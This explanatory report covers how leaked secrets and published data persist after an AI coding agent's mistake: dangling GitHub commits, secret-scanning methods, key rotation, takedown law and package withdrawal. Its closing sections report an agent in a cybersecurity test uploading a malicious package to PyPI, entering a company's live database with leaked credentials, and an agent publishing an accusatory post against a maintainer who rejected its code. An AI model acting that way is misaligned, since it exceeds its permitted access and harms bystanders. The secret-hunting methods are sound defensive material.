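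Independent archives copy public code on purpose. Software Heritage, a nonprofit archive that the French research institute Inria launched in 2016, regularly collects repositories from GitHub and other hosts. It doesn't inspect or filter the code, and it keeps its copy when the owner deletes the original. GitHub supports this work, and its archive program includes every public repository unless the owner opts out, according to GitHub's *Persistence of public repositories*. Archives may well have missed D, though, because it left its branch after seven minutes.

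Software Heritage removes material after a legitimate request, but other organizations run mirrors of the archive under their own countries' laws. Under Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors*, those organizations should block access to the removed material quickly, then decide for themselves whether to delete it.

If the billing company's repository is private, public event logs and archives shouldn't have the commit. The company still has to consider its employees' clones, its pull requests and its build system.

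### Why an unknown hash doesn't protect a commit

To open a dangling commit on GitHub, a stranger needs its hash. There are $16^{40}$ possible hashes, or about $1.5 \times 10^{48}$, so guessing a full one is hopeless. But Git and GitHub accept a shortened hash of as few as four digits if only one commit matches it, which leaves

$$16^4 = 65{,}536$$

possibilities. Brizinov gives GitHub's limit as 5,000 programmed requests an hour for a registered user. Trying every four-digit hash at that rate takes about 13 hours, which agrees with the estimate of half a day per repository from GitGuardian, another company that sells secret detection.

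The first four digits of a commit's hash identify it only if no other commit's hash begins with the same four. With $n$ other commits, the chance of this is $(1 - 1/65{,}536)^n$, which is about 98% for 1,000 commits and 22% for 100,000. Large repositories take longer to search because they often require more digits, and each extra digit multiplies the number of guesses by 16.

Anyone can usually find the hash of an overwritten commit without guessing. GitHub publishes a feed of activity in public repositories, and each push event lists the commit that the branch pointed to before the push. Neodyme's *Hidden GitHub Commits and How to Reveal Them* shows how to get the hash from this feed and use it to open the commit. GH Archive, an independent project, saves the feed in hourly files that anyone can download, so the hash remains available after GitHub's feed no longer lists it.

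The force-push can even make the commit easier to find, because a push that moves a branch backward stands out among millions of ordinary pushes and suggests that somebody wanted to remove something.

### The scan of force-pushed commits

Brizinov used that pattern to search GitHub for secrets, in work published with Truffle Security in 2025. The scan had four steps:

1. Take the push events in GH Archive since 2020 and keep those that contain no new commits. Such an event usually means that somebody reset a branch to an earlier point and force-pushed it.
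2. Read the hash of the commit that the branch pointed to before the push.
3. Fetch that commit from GitHub.
4. Search it with TruffleHog, Truffle Security's scanner, which also tests whether the secrets it finds still work.

Brizinov reports finding thousands of working secrets. Leon reports "hundreds" in Truffle Security's own account, *How to Scan Force Pushed Commits for Secrets*, and neither gives an exact number. MongoDB database passwords were the most common, mostly from the side projects of students and junior developers. GitHub access tokens and keys for Amazon's cloud were the most valuable. Many of the secrets were in `.env` files, where programs keep their settings.

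Companies paid Brizinov about $25,000 in bounties for reporting the leaks. One token gave administrator access to every repository of Istio, an open-source project that manages traffic between the parts of large applications. An attacker could have used it to insert malicious code into software that Google, IBM and many others use. The Istio team revoked the token soon after Brizinov reported it.

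Leon also estimated the number of commits that remain accessible. In a sample of 1,500 repositories, force-pushes without new commits left an average of 3.68 dangling commits each. GH Archive has about 15 million such events, so if the sample is typical, they left about 55 million dangling commits. Truffle Security's *Force Push Secret Scanner* (2025) acknowledges that this method misses cases where a developer resets the branch, adds a clean commit and then force-pushes, so the real total is probably higher.

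Most of these commits are harmless, since developers also force-push to tidy up their work. Even several thousand working secrets would be far fewer than one per thousand dangling commits. But the scan counted only secrets that still worked, sometimes years after the leak, and many others had presumably expired or been replaced by then.

### Deleted forks and deleted repositories

Shared storage can keep commits accessible even after the repository is deleted. Leon's *Anyone can Access Deleted and Private Repository Data on GitHub* describes three ways this happens.

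When a developer forks a public repository, commits something to the fork and then deletes the fork, the commit remains accessible through the original repository. Leon found 40 working API keys from deleted forks of three popular repositories belonging to a large AI company. Developers had apparently put their own keys into example files, finished their work and deleted the fork.

In the second case, the owner deletes a public repository that has forks. GitHub then makes one of the forks the new head of the network and keeps the original's commits. Leon reported to a major technology company that it had published a private key for an employee's GitHub account. The company immediately deleted the repository, but Leon could still open the commit with the key through a fork that had never copied it.

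In the third case, a company keeps a private fork of a private repository and later makes the original public. Leon found that anyone could then open anything committed to the private fork before the original became public. Commits made to the fork afterward stayed private.

Leon reported this to GitHub, which regards it as intended behavior. GitGuardian notes that others had reported the same behavior in 2018. The behavior had not changed by July 2026, when GitHub's documentation still warned that commits can remain accessible after someone deletes a fork.

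GitHub's *Upcoming changes to data retention for Events API* (2024) announced that from January 30, 2025, GitHub's activity feed would go back only 30 days instead of 90. The shorter window makes little difference to a searcher who uses GH Archive. GitHub (2025) then announced that from October 7, 2025, push events would no longer include commit summaries or counts. Harness, which sells tools for measuring software teams' work, had to recover data it lost through this change.

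Brizinov's filter relied on the missing details, so it would need adapting for newer pushes, but GitHub says it still provides the identifiers needed to look the details up separately. Events now appear almost immediately, when they previously took up to eight hours, so strangers can learn the hash of a mistaken commit sooner. GitHub said it made the change to improve speed and reduce server load, and did not present it as protection for deleted commits.

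### GitHub's removal procedure

GitHub does have a procedure for removing a commit completely. GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* tells users to revoke or replace an exposed key first, because that may solve the problem by itself. The rest of the procedure is mainly for data that cannot be replaced, such as customers' addresses:

1. **Rewrite the history.** In a new clone, the owner runs `git-filter-repo`, a program that removes a file or piece of text from every commit. If the file once had another name, the owner must list that as well. This cleans one copy on one machine.
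2. **Update GitHub.** The owner force-pushes all the rewritten branches and tags, after turning off any protection that blocks force-pushes. The old commits remain in GitHub's storage, cached pages, pull requests and forks.
3. **Ask GitHub Support to purge the data.** The owner supplies the repository's name, the first commit that changed and the number of pull requests affected. Support then deletes the pull requests or their references to the data, runs garbage collection and removes the cached pages. Clones and outside archives keep their copies.
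4. **Coordinate with everyone who has a clone.** They should delete it and download a new one, or carefully clean the one they have. The owner cannot check that everybody has done so.

Support can refuse at the third step. It doesn't remove data that isn't sensitive, and it helps with an exposed key only if replacing the key would not deal with the risk. So the billing company would probably have to replace its key and leave D where it is.

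Forks can also block the purge. A single remaining reference in any branch, tag, pull request or fork prevents garbage collection from removing the data completely, according to GitHub's instructions for companies that run it on their own servers. The company would have to persuade each fork's owner to clean or delete the fork, and GitHub won't supply their contact details. After a successful purge, GitHub may still have the data internally. In a 2022 account of its garbage collection, GitHub described moving deleted objects to a separate "limbo" repository, from which it can restore any it turns out to need.

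Sensitive data can return to GitHub even after it has been removed. This happens if a colleague with a clone made before the removal pulls the latest changes and pushes their own.

### How rewriting draws attention to the data

Suppose the agent had added the key in B instead of D. Removing the key from B would produce a new commit, B′, with a different hash. C records B's hash as its parent, so Git would also have to replace C with C′, and then D with D′. Anything that relied on the old hashes would break, including digital signatures on the commits and some comments on open pull requests.

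Anyone with an old clone can see that the history has changed, and if they compare B with B′, the only difference in the files is the missing key. GitHub lists this among the side effects of rewriting. They might have had the key in their clone for months without noticing it.

Software Heritage has a similar problem with its mirrors, which need a list of removed material to block it. If someone has published a victim's home address in a repository, an abuser could use the list to find the address on a mirror and copy it before the mirror blocks it.

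For this reason, rewriting history is a poor remedy for a key the company can replace. It makes more sense for data that stays harmful. In May 2026, a public repository exposed access keys belonging to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and a detailed map of its cloud systems. Ayrey, in *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live 2 Days After Krebs Reported It Leaked* (2026), points out that anyone who copied the repository before it went offline still has the map. CISA could replace the keys, but would have to redesign its systems to make the map useless. The repository had existed for six months, so purging it then could protect the map only from people who had not yet copied it.

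### Coding agents that push on their own

In the billing example, commit D was reversible until the agent pushed it, because it existed only on the agent's machine and restoring the 10:00 snapshot would have removed it completely.

Restoring the files with Cline or Hermes would have left D on the local branch. If the agent then committed its corrected files as E and pushed, Git would upload D too, because D is E's parent. The operator would have to check the unpushed commits as well as the files.

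Restoring the whole machine after the push leaves the local branch at C and the host's branch at D, so Git refuses the agent's next push. The usual advice is to download the host's version first, which brings the key back. Force-pushing instead leaves D in the host's storage and may also remove commits that colleagues have added since. Git's `--force-with-lease` option reduces the risk to colleagues' commits by refusing the push if the host's branch has changed since the agent last checked it.

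The restored agent might also make the same commit again. A commit's ID depends on the time as well as the files, so the second commit gets a new ID. The host then stores two commits containing the key, and a cleanup that targets only one leaves the other.

The rollback also erases the local reflog, which would have listed D's hash. The operator should therefore download the host's current state to a separate clone and note the hash before force-pushing. Without the hash, the company will find it harder to check whether the commit is still accessible.

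Many teams let an agent push only to its own branch and have a person review its pull request before merging. This keeps faulty code out of the main branch, but the key has already left the machine by the time the reviewer sees it, and the pull request adds a reference that the team cannot delete without GitHub's help. Preventing the leak requires a check before the push. GitHub recommends scanning for secrets before each commit and turning on push protection, which blocks a push if it detects a secret. Neither will reliably catch a customer list or an internal document, so someone has to check the agent's commits for those before they are pushed.

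## What does replacing a leaked credential fix?

The billing agent's key is still readable on the code-hosting service, and the company may never get every copy deleted. But the company can rotate the key, which means replacing it with a new one. Rotating a credential (a key, password or token) stops strangers from using the old one, provided the company also revokes it, but it doesn't undo anything they have already done.

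### Why a new key leaves the old one working

Many services let a customer have several working keys at once so that programs can switch keys without interruption. Creating a new key therefore doesn't disable the old one. Revoking the old key makes the service refuse it, but an intruder who is already connected may stay connected, because some services check credentials only when a session begins. The intruder may also have exchanged the key for a temporary token that works until it expires.

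| Step | What it does | What a thief may still have |
|---|---|---|
| Create a new key | Gives the company's programs a replacement | The old key, which still works |
| Revoke the old key | Makes the service refuse it | Open sessions and tokens obtained with the key |
| End live sessions | Disconnects everyone who logged in with the key | Tokens that allow a new connection |
| Cancel those tokens | Closes the access that came from the key | Copied data, and any accounts or keys the thief created |

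*Railway's security incident* (Datta, 2026) describes these differences for Prisma Postgres, a hosted database. The old password can keep working after a customer runs Prisma's `connection rotate` command, so the customer must also delete the old credential. When Datta did this on a test database, the service rejected the old password immediately. Deletion doesn't end open sessions, so a customer who suspects that a stranger has one must contact Prisma support.

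A full replacement usually goes in this order:

1. Create the new key, with no more permissions than the programs need.
2. Put it everywhere the old key was in use, and restart those programs.
3. Revoke the old key with the company that issued it.
4. End open sessions and cancel tokens obtained with the old key.
5. Try the old key once to make sure the service refuses it.
6. Review the access logs, and remove any accounts, keys or permissions that an intruder added.

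The second step can take a long time because copies of a key spread. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzed secrets that malware had collected from 6,943 developers' computers and build servers. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine.

This order keeps the company's programs running, but the leaked key also keeps working until the third step. If a stranger may already be using the key, revoking it first is better, even though this interrupts the programs. Northflank, a cloud hosting company, told customers to do this after a breach in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Breach* (2026). If the billing project's repository is public, the company should also revoke the key first, since half an hour without a billing program will probably cost less than half an hour of a stranger using its account.

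Replacing most of the credentials may not be enough. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) describes a breach at Zeabur, another hosting company. Zeabur replaced its credentials after an August 2026 break-in but missed some administrator tokens from January 2024 that had no expiration date. In October, an attacker used Zeabur's own leaked credentials to read about 3.2 million records of customers' settings.

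### What an intruder may have done in the meantime

Suppose a stranger finds the billing key soon after the 10:03 push, uses it to open a database session at 10:15, and obtains a one-hour token at 10:24. The company revokes the key at 10:25, 22 minutes after the leak, but the stranger still has access. The token works until 11:24, and the session stays open until the company restarts the database at 11:40.

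During that time, the stranger could have copied customer records, run up charges or created a new administrator account. Revoking the key undoes none of these. A new account is the most urgent problem because it lets the stranger return after the company thinks it has fixed the leak.

Attackers can also use one leaked credential to steal others. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) describes an attack on LiteLLM, software that passes programs' requests to AI models. Nobody had revoked a leaked master key, and attackers used it to steal GitHub tokens. They then used the tokens to publish a malicious version of the software, which stole credentials from the people who installed it. By then, revoking the master key would not have protected the GitHub tokens or the users' credentials.

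The company therefore has to check the logs of every service that accepted the key to see what happened while the stranger had access. It should look for new accounts and permissions, large downloads, unfamiliar network addresses and unexpected charges. The logs also help it decide whether it must notify anyone about exposed personal data.

A rollback makes this review harder because it removes the billing agent's own record of what it did. The agent was using the same key, so the company has to work out which requests in the service's log came from the agent and which came from a stranger. Giving each agent its own key and keeping a separate log of its tool calls both help.

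Some logs don't contain enough detail. Prisma's query history shows when someone last ran a type of query but not which credential they used, so Datta suggests looking for queries that the application never makes. Staff may also not know how to do the review. After the UK's Ministry of Justice (2025) leaked several secrets publicly, its follow-up tasks included finding where a token had been in use, writing a guide to revoking it, and checking whether staff could search the audit logs without an administrator.

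### How many leaked secrets still work

Many owners never revoke a leaked secret. GitGuardian scans public commits on GitHub and tests some of the secrets it finds. In January 2026, it retested credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked. A year earlier, nearly 70% of the same group had still worked.

These figures exclude secrets that their owners revoked before GitGuardian first tested them, so they don't mean that 64% of all leaked secrets keep working for four years. Some of the working secrets may also belong to abandoned projects with nothing worth stealing. GitGuardian sells tools for finding secrets, so it benefits when companies worry about leaks. Still, its result is consistent with Brizinov's discovery of thousands of working secrets in old force-pushed commits.

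GitGuardian attributes the delay partly to fear of breaking things. A team that doesn't know which programs use a key can't predict what revoking it will break, so it leaves the key active. Taking down the exposed copy doesn't disable the key. About 18% of the exposed registries of packaged software that GitGuardian found went offline within weeks, and in several cases the credentials in them still worked afterward.

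Recent measurements of how quickly strangers try to use an exposed cloud key are harder to find. The billing company should assume someone could have the key within minutes, because GitHub's public feed now lists pushes almost immediately.

### Whether coding agents leak more secrets

GitGuardian counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Nearly half matched only general patterns rather than the format of a particular service's keys, so some may not have been real secrets.

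It also compared commits that named Claude Code as a co-author with other public commits. Over the year, 3.2% of the Claude Code commits exposed a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The monthly figures changed a lot:

| Period in 2025 | Secrets per 1,000 Claude Code commits | Compared with human commits |
|---|---|---|
| August, the peak | 31 | About 2.4 times as many |
| December | 13 | About the same |

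The annual figure of 3.2% is higher than the peak month's 31 per 1,000 (3.1%), which is impossible for an average of the months. GitGuardian must have calculated the two differently or made an error. The monthly comparison is more useful because it shows that the gap had closed by the end of the year.

Larger commits may explain much of the gap. From April, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as human ones on average, so the rate of leaks per line may have been similar. The users may have differed too, since AI tools attract people with little programming experience. GitGuardian links the later improvement to the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, although the rate had already peaked in August. The comparison leaves out AI-assisted commits that don't name the tool, and models have changed so much since 2025 that it is weak evidence about today's agents.

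### How a rollback can undo a rotation

Agents' keys are often stored in files that a checkpoint covers. Popular setup guides for MCP tell users to put keys directly in configuration files. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025, and 2,117 of them worked when it tested them.

Suppose the billing company creates a new key at 10:25 and puts it in the agent's configuration. At noon, the operator restores the 10:00 snapshot to fix an unrelated problem, which brings back the old key. If the company has revoked that key, the agent's requests fail and somebody notices. If it hasn't, the agent goes back to using the leaked key without any sign of trouble.

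Datta warns Prisma's customers against keeping an old key active as a "rollback path", which operators may be tempted to do so that old checkpoints still work. It is better for the agent to fetch its current key from a separate secret store whenever it starts. A snapshot that includes memory can still bring back a running program with the old key loaded, so the operator should restart that program after restoring the machine.

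The restored agent could also leak the new key if it repeats the 10:03 push with that key in its files. The operator should fix the cause of the leak before giving the agent a new key.

Restoring the secret store itself can bring back a used token. *ACRFence* cites a 2024 bug report about Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing secrets and issuing tokens. Someone used a single-use token to create a snapshot of Vault's database. After they restored the snapshot, the token reappeared and nobody could revoke it. The snapshot had presumably copied the token before Vault marked it as used.

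Ordinary revocations could disappear in the same way. If the database contains the list of valid tokens, restoring a snapshot from 10:00 makes a token revoked at 10:25 valid again. The company then has to repeat every revocation since the snapshot, which requires a list of them stored outside the database.

Someone could exploit this deliberately. *ACRFence* describes a manager who gives an agent a single-use approval to delete one customer's data, which the agent uses. A dishonest employee then rewinds the agent to the moment before the deletion and tells it to use the approval to delete another customer's data. In the paper's test, this worked in both attempts when the service checked only the approval's digital signature. The service rejected the reuse when it kept its own list of used approvals. Rolling back the agent doesn't change that list, but restoring the service's database could.

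### The Railway breach

In October 2026, an attacker broke into Railway, a company that hosts other companies' applications. The breach did not result from an AI agent's mistake, but it is a useful example because Railway and its customers had to replace a very large number of credentials at once.

Railway's customers store their keys as environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it starts. Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues (2026), in *Incident Report*, give Railway's own account of the attack:

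| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| October 20, 07:28 | The attacker exploits an unknown flaw in the build servers and steals a credential |
| October 20, 13:58 | An alert about unusual requests reaches an engineer |
| October 20, 17:28 | Railway revokes and replaces the stolen credential |
| October 21, 07:22 | Railway halts customers' builds for the second time |
| October 21, 09:24 | Railway finishes removing the attacker |
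| October 21, 20:19 | Railway invalidates every user session and token |
| October 22, 22:49 | Builds are available again on all plans |

The stolen credential worked for ten hours. It was meant only for building applications, but an internal scheduling system accepted it too. The attacker used that system to read variables from other builds and then obtained a copy of Railway's source code.

After the credential was revoked at 17:28, the attacker still had the code. According to TechRadar's *Cloud hosting firm Railway says recent breach leads to $740,000*, the attacker found a misconfigured login mechanism in the code and used it to get temporary cloud credentials. With those, the attacker reached a database of customers' encrypted variables and information on how to decrypt them. Railway had let customers resume building in the meantime because it believed it had contained the attack.

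Cooper and colleagues estimate that the attacker decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. The investigators couldn't tell which values the attacker had recovered, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Says Variables in Up to 100,000 Workspaces Could Have Been Exposed* (2026). Railway therefore advised all its customers to replace every key they had stored there, including the large majority who were probably unaffected.

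Railway could cancel its own sessions and tokens, but not keys that other companies had issued. *Security Disclosure* (Cooper, 2026) says Railway asked AI providers to revoke customers' keys, and Datta cites developers who reported that their providers had done so. Customers had to revoke the rest themselves. Changing a key in Railway's settings wasn't enough, because the company that issued the old key would still accept it.

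The announcement also told customers that Railway had paused all deployments. A new key takes effect on Railway only after the customer redeploys the application, so for up to 26 hours after the announcement, customers could revoke an old key but might not be able to start using its replacement. They had to choose between taking their application offline and leaving a possibly stolen key active.

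The attacker seems to have mainly wanted AI keys, probably to sell them. Unauthorized use of the stolen keys came to roughly $740,000. TechRadar reports that Railway is asking the AI providers for refunds and has promised to cover whatever they refuse. OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models, has declined to give refunds, according to iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys*. Even if customers get their money back, someone still has to pay for the usage. A spending limit can keep the loss small, and one developer whom Datta cites credited a $50 cap with containing the charges.

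Some customers may also have lost cryptocurrency. Stone (2026) reports in *Railway Breach Linked to $371K in Drained Crypto Wallets* that the security researcher Taylor Monahan connected the breach to thefts of about $371,000 from more than 200 wallet addresses. Railway has not confirmed the connection. Ordinary wallets have no issuer that can revoke a stolen private key, so the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it.

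## How far can published content be withdrawn?

A company can make a leaked key useless by revoking it, but a published home address or false accusation can do harm wherever a copy exists. The company has to get each copy removed separately, and different people control the copies.

Suppose the billing agent also publishes a page on the company's website listing customers with overdue bills and their home addresses. Nobody notices for two days. By then Google has indexed the page, somebody has copied it to a forum, and the Internet Archive, a nonprofit that keeps old versions of web pages, has saved it. Rolling back the agent's machine changes none of these copies.

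### Four kinds of removal

People say that something has been "taken down" when they may mean any of four things:

| Act | Who decides | Usual grounds | How long it takes | What stays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the source | The publisher | None needed | Minutes | Every copy elsewhere |
| Taking down a hosted copy | The site hosting the copy | Copyright, privacy law, intimate images or the site's own rules | 48 hours for intimate images in the US; often no fixed limit otherwise | Copies on other sites |
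| Delisting from search | Each search engine | An outdated result, personal information, copyright or EU privacy law | Often days; EU law allows a month or more | The page itself, and results in other search engines |
| Removing an archive copy | The archive | Its own policy or a legal request | No fixed limit | Copies that others have downloaded |

The company should save a copy of the page and the web server's access log, because it will need both to decide whether it has to report the exposure. They show whose details were on the page and how often people opened it. It should then delete the page right away, since visitors and automated crawlers can copy it for as long as it is up. Many sites also use a content delivery network, a set of servers that keep copies of pages close to visitors. If the company's site does, the company has to clear the page from those servers too, or some visitors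 may still see it.

### Copyright notices

The best-known way to remove somebody else's copy in the United States is a notice under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The law protects a host from paying damages for its users' copyright infringement if, among other conditions, it removes infringing material when the owner complains. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes the procedure:

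1. The copyright owner or their representative sends the host a signed notice that identifies the work and the location of the copy. They must declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have the right to act for the owner.
2. The host removes the copy "expeditiously" and tells the user who posted it. The law sets no number of hours, though larger hosts generally have to act faster.
3. The user can send a counter-notice declaring that the removal was a mistake.
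4. The host restores the copy 10 to 14 business days later, unless the owner has sued the user by then.

A host doesn't have to comply with a copyright takedown notice, but does so to keep its protection from damages. That protection matters less to a foreign site that US courts are unlikely to reach. A notice also covers only the copies it identifies, so the copyright owner has to send another if someone reposts the material.

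The main limitation of a Section 512 notice is that it must be about copyright. A customer on the overdue list can't send one, because they don't own the text. The company may not own it either. US copyright protects only human authorship, so a page that an agent wrote by itself may have no copyright owner. Names and addresses are facts, which copyright doesn't cover. A company that knowingly makes a false claim of infringement may have to pay the other side's damages and legal fees. Section 512 would be much more useful if the agent had published a manual that employees wrote.

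### The 48-hour rule for intimate images

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets a removal deadline, but only for intimate images published without the consent of the person in them. That person sends the platform a signed request that identifies the image and states that they didn't consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find and remove any known identical copies. The rule covers both real images and AI-generated ones that a reasonable viewer couldn't tell from real ones.

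The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, began enforcing the rule on May 19, 2026, with penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. It has since sent warning letters to 12 sites that generate fake nude images, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites to comply* (2026).

A cropped version of the image may need a separate request because it isn't identical, and a copy on another platform certainly needs one. The FTC therefore encourages platforms to store hashes of removed images, so they can recognize an image if someone uploads it again, and to share the hashes with other platforms.

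The Act has no counter-notice procedure and protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, so a platform that is unsure has good reason to remove the image. The Act does not help the billing company's customers, because a home address is not an intimate image.

### Search results and European privacy law

Delisting makes a page harder to find but leaves it online. Google has separate tools for different situations:

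- The owner of a site can hide one of its pages from results for about six months. If the page is still online after that, it can reappear.
- Anyone can report an outdated result, where Google still shows text that the page no longer contains.
- A person can ask Google to remove results that show their home address, phone number or certain other private details, even if the page is still up. Google may refuse if it considers the page valuable to the public, as with a news report.

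In the billing case, the company would use the first tool for its own page. The customers would need the third tool for the forum copy and would have to repeat the process with other search engines.

People in the European Union have stronger rights under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). They can ask an organization to erase their personal data on several grounds, such as that it had no lawful reason to use the data. The organization normally has a month to respond and can take two more for complex requests. It can refuse if it needs the data for purposes such as free expression, a legal duty or archiving in the public interest. If it made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others using the data that the person wants all copies and links erased. A company with European customers may therefore have to contact the forum itself.

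The EU's highest court extended these rights to search engines in 2014, in a case against Google. A person can ask a search engine to remove a result from searches for their name, even if the page is lawful and stays online. The search engine weighs the person's privacy against the public's interest in the information, and the person can challenge its decision before a regulator or a court. After a successful request, searching for a customer's name would no longer bring up the forum post, but searching for the company's name and "unpaid bills" still could. In 2019, the court ruled that EU law doesn't require Google to remove results from its versions for countries outside the EU.

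### Web archives

Site owners can email the Internet Archive to ask it to exclude their pages from the Wayback Machine, its public collection of old web pages. The Archive reviews each request but doesn't promise to agree or to act by a certain time, and there is little public data on how often it agrees. The billing company has a better case for excluding its own page than for excluding the forum's copy, which is on someone else's site.

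Pages are harder to withdraw from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that collects web pages in bulk for anyone to download. By its own count, its October 2026 collection contains 2.16 billion pages. Common Crawl's executive director explains in *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025) that the organization can't edit its archive files after publishing them without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later collections and hides them from its public search tools, but the old files still contain them.

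Publishers and Common Crawl disagree about how honestly Common Crawl has described its removals. *The Atlantic* reported in November 2025 that a search for the *New York Times* website in any collection from 2013 to 2022 returned "no captures", although most of those collections contained its articles. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the investigation found incorrect results for more than 1,000 other domains, and that at least one publisher had relied on the search tool and concluded that its content was gone. Skrenta denies misleading anyone and says the tool was never meant to confirm removals, so on either account an empty search result is not evidence that Common Crawl has deleted anything.

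The dispute has continued. *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a legal letter from Digital Content Next, a US publishers' trade group, alleging that Common Crawl sometimes confirmed it was complying with a request, then said much later that the cost of solving technical problems had prevented it from doing so. The marketing agency Digital Applied (2026) repeats a report that Danish publishers waited more than six months for about half of their material to be removed. The publishers have a commercial interest in the dispute, but Skrenta also concedes that removal has been neither instant nor complete.

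Since September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) has published a list of the legal opt-out requests it receives, because many users of its data didn't know about them. The list lets careful users skip the material, but it does not force anyone to delete files they have already downloaded.

Common Crawl collects only part of the web each month, so it could easily have missed a page that was online for two days. The billing company can search the index once that month's collection is out. It should do this before asking for removal, because an empty result afterward could just mean that Common Crawl has hidden the page.

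### AI training and AI assistants

A copy in Common Crawl can be used to train a language model. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025) describes the archive as central to most AI training. Tobitt reports that the *New York Times*, in its lawsuit against OpenAI, said Common Crawl made up 60% of the training mix for GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind today's chatbots.

During training, a model processes huge amounts of text, which slightly adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The finished model contains no file or address where the page is stored, so there is no location to list in an ordinary takedown notice, which asks a host to disable access to material at a particular location. Models are more likely to memorize text that appears many times in their training data, so a list that appeared once has probably left little trace,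 but it's hard to be sure.

The developer has three main options. It can retrain the model without the page, which is far too expensive for a single request. It can try "unlearning", which adjusts the parameters to suppress particular information, though researchers have often recovered the suppressed information. Or it can filter the model's answers, which stops most users from seeing the information but leaves the model unchanged. A filter on the developer's own service also doesn't affect downloaded copies of the model. European regulators have said that a model can contain personal data, so the right to erasure may apply, but it is unsettled what a developer would have to do to comply.

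AI assistants that search the web can keep quoting the page after the company deletes it if they use a saved copy instead of fetching the live page. They stop only when they refresh that copy. Answers the assistants have already given stay in users' conversations and wherever users pasted them. Delisting the page from Google helps only if the assistant relies on Google's results.

### Withdrawing a software package

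Software can spread faster than a web page because other programs download it automatically. Developers publish reusable pieces of code, called packages, in public registries. The largest are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Both let an owner either discourage people from using a release or delete it:

| Registry | Withdrawing a release | Deleting a release |
|---|---|---|
| npm | "Deprecating" adds a warning, but anyone can still install it | "Unpublishing" removes it. In the first 72 hours, the owner can do this if no other public package depends on it. After that, the package must also have a single owner and fewer than 300 downloads in the past week |
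| PyPI | "Yanking" makes installers skip it unless a project asks for that exact version | The owner can delete it, after which nobody can download it from PyPI |

Npm restricts deletion because other people's software can stop working. In 2016, a developer unpublished `left-pad`, an 11-line package, and builds failed across thousands of projects that relied on it directly or indirectly. Withdrawing a release is therefore better than deleting it if the problem is an ordinary bug. If the release contains a secret, personal data or malicious code, the owner should delete it, and on npm may have to ask the registry's staff to do it. The corrected release needs a new version number because the owner can't replace the files under the old one.

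Deleting a release removes only the registry's own copy. Many companies run a mirror, an internal copy of the packages they use, which can keep supplying the deleted release. Developers' machines keep downloaded packages in a cache, and finished programs often have the package's code built into them. Even new installations of a withdrawn release can continue, because many projects have a lock file that lists the exact versions to install.

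People can also copy a release by hand. Last Week in AI, a news digest, reports that Anthropic accidentally included the source code of Claude Code in an npm release on March 31, 2026. Copies appeared on GitHub within hours, and 50,000 users bookmarked one of them in under two hours. Deleting the npm release could not remove these copies.

### The package Claude Mythos 5 uploaded

In 2026, an AI agent running on the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the real PyPI during one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The agent had instructions to find a hidden piece of information on a fictional company's systems. It was told in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the test connected to the internet.

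The package was public for about an hour before PyPI's security systems removed it automatically, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In that time, 15 outside systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic's follow-up that September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that all 15 probably belonged to security companies that install new packages in isolated environments to check them for malware. One company's scanner leaked its credentials to the agent, which used them to get into the company's live database.

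An hour is fast for a takedown, and the removal probably prevented further installations. But it didn't undo the effects of code that had already run or revoke credentials the agent already had. It also didn't stop the agent, which was preparing another malicious package when its session ran out of time. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that the agent had neither contacted nor known about the 15 systems, which fetched the package as part of their normal operation. The package was new and had no regular users. A malicious version of a popular package could reach far more machines in an hour.

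Anthropic discovered the incident long after PyPI's systems had detected it. It began reviewing old test records on July 23, 2026, after OpenAI disclosed a similar case, and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day it had found this incident and two others. On July 27, it notified the affected organizations but had trouble reaching one. The two it reached had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic also gave PyPI's staff technical details to help them identify the package.

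### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python package for drawing charts. In February 2026, a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code, and Shambaugh rejected it. Willison (2026) recounts that the account replied with a link to a blog post accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. The AI Incident Database dates the incident to February 11.

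The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent built with the open-source software OpenClaw. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent. 404 Media reported at the time that there was no way to tell.

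Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a response, hoping to get the facts out before the accusation spread. The story soon went viral on the forum Hacker News and reached the *Wall Street Journal*. Willison linked to Shambaugh's account, as did *Malicious AI* by the security writer Schneier (2026), so many readers probably saw the accusation and the response together. Shambaugh considers the response a success so far, but doubts the next targets will be as well prepared.

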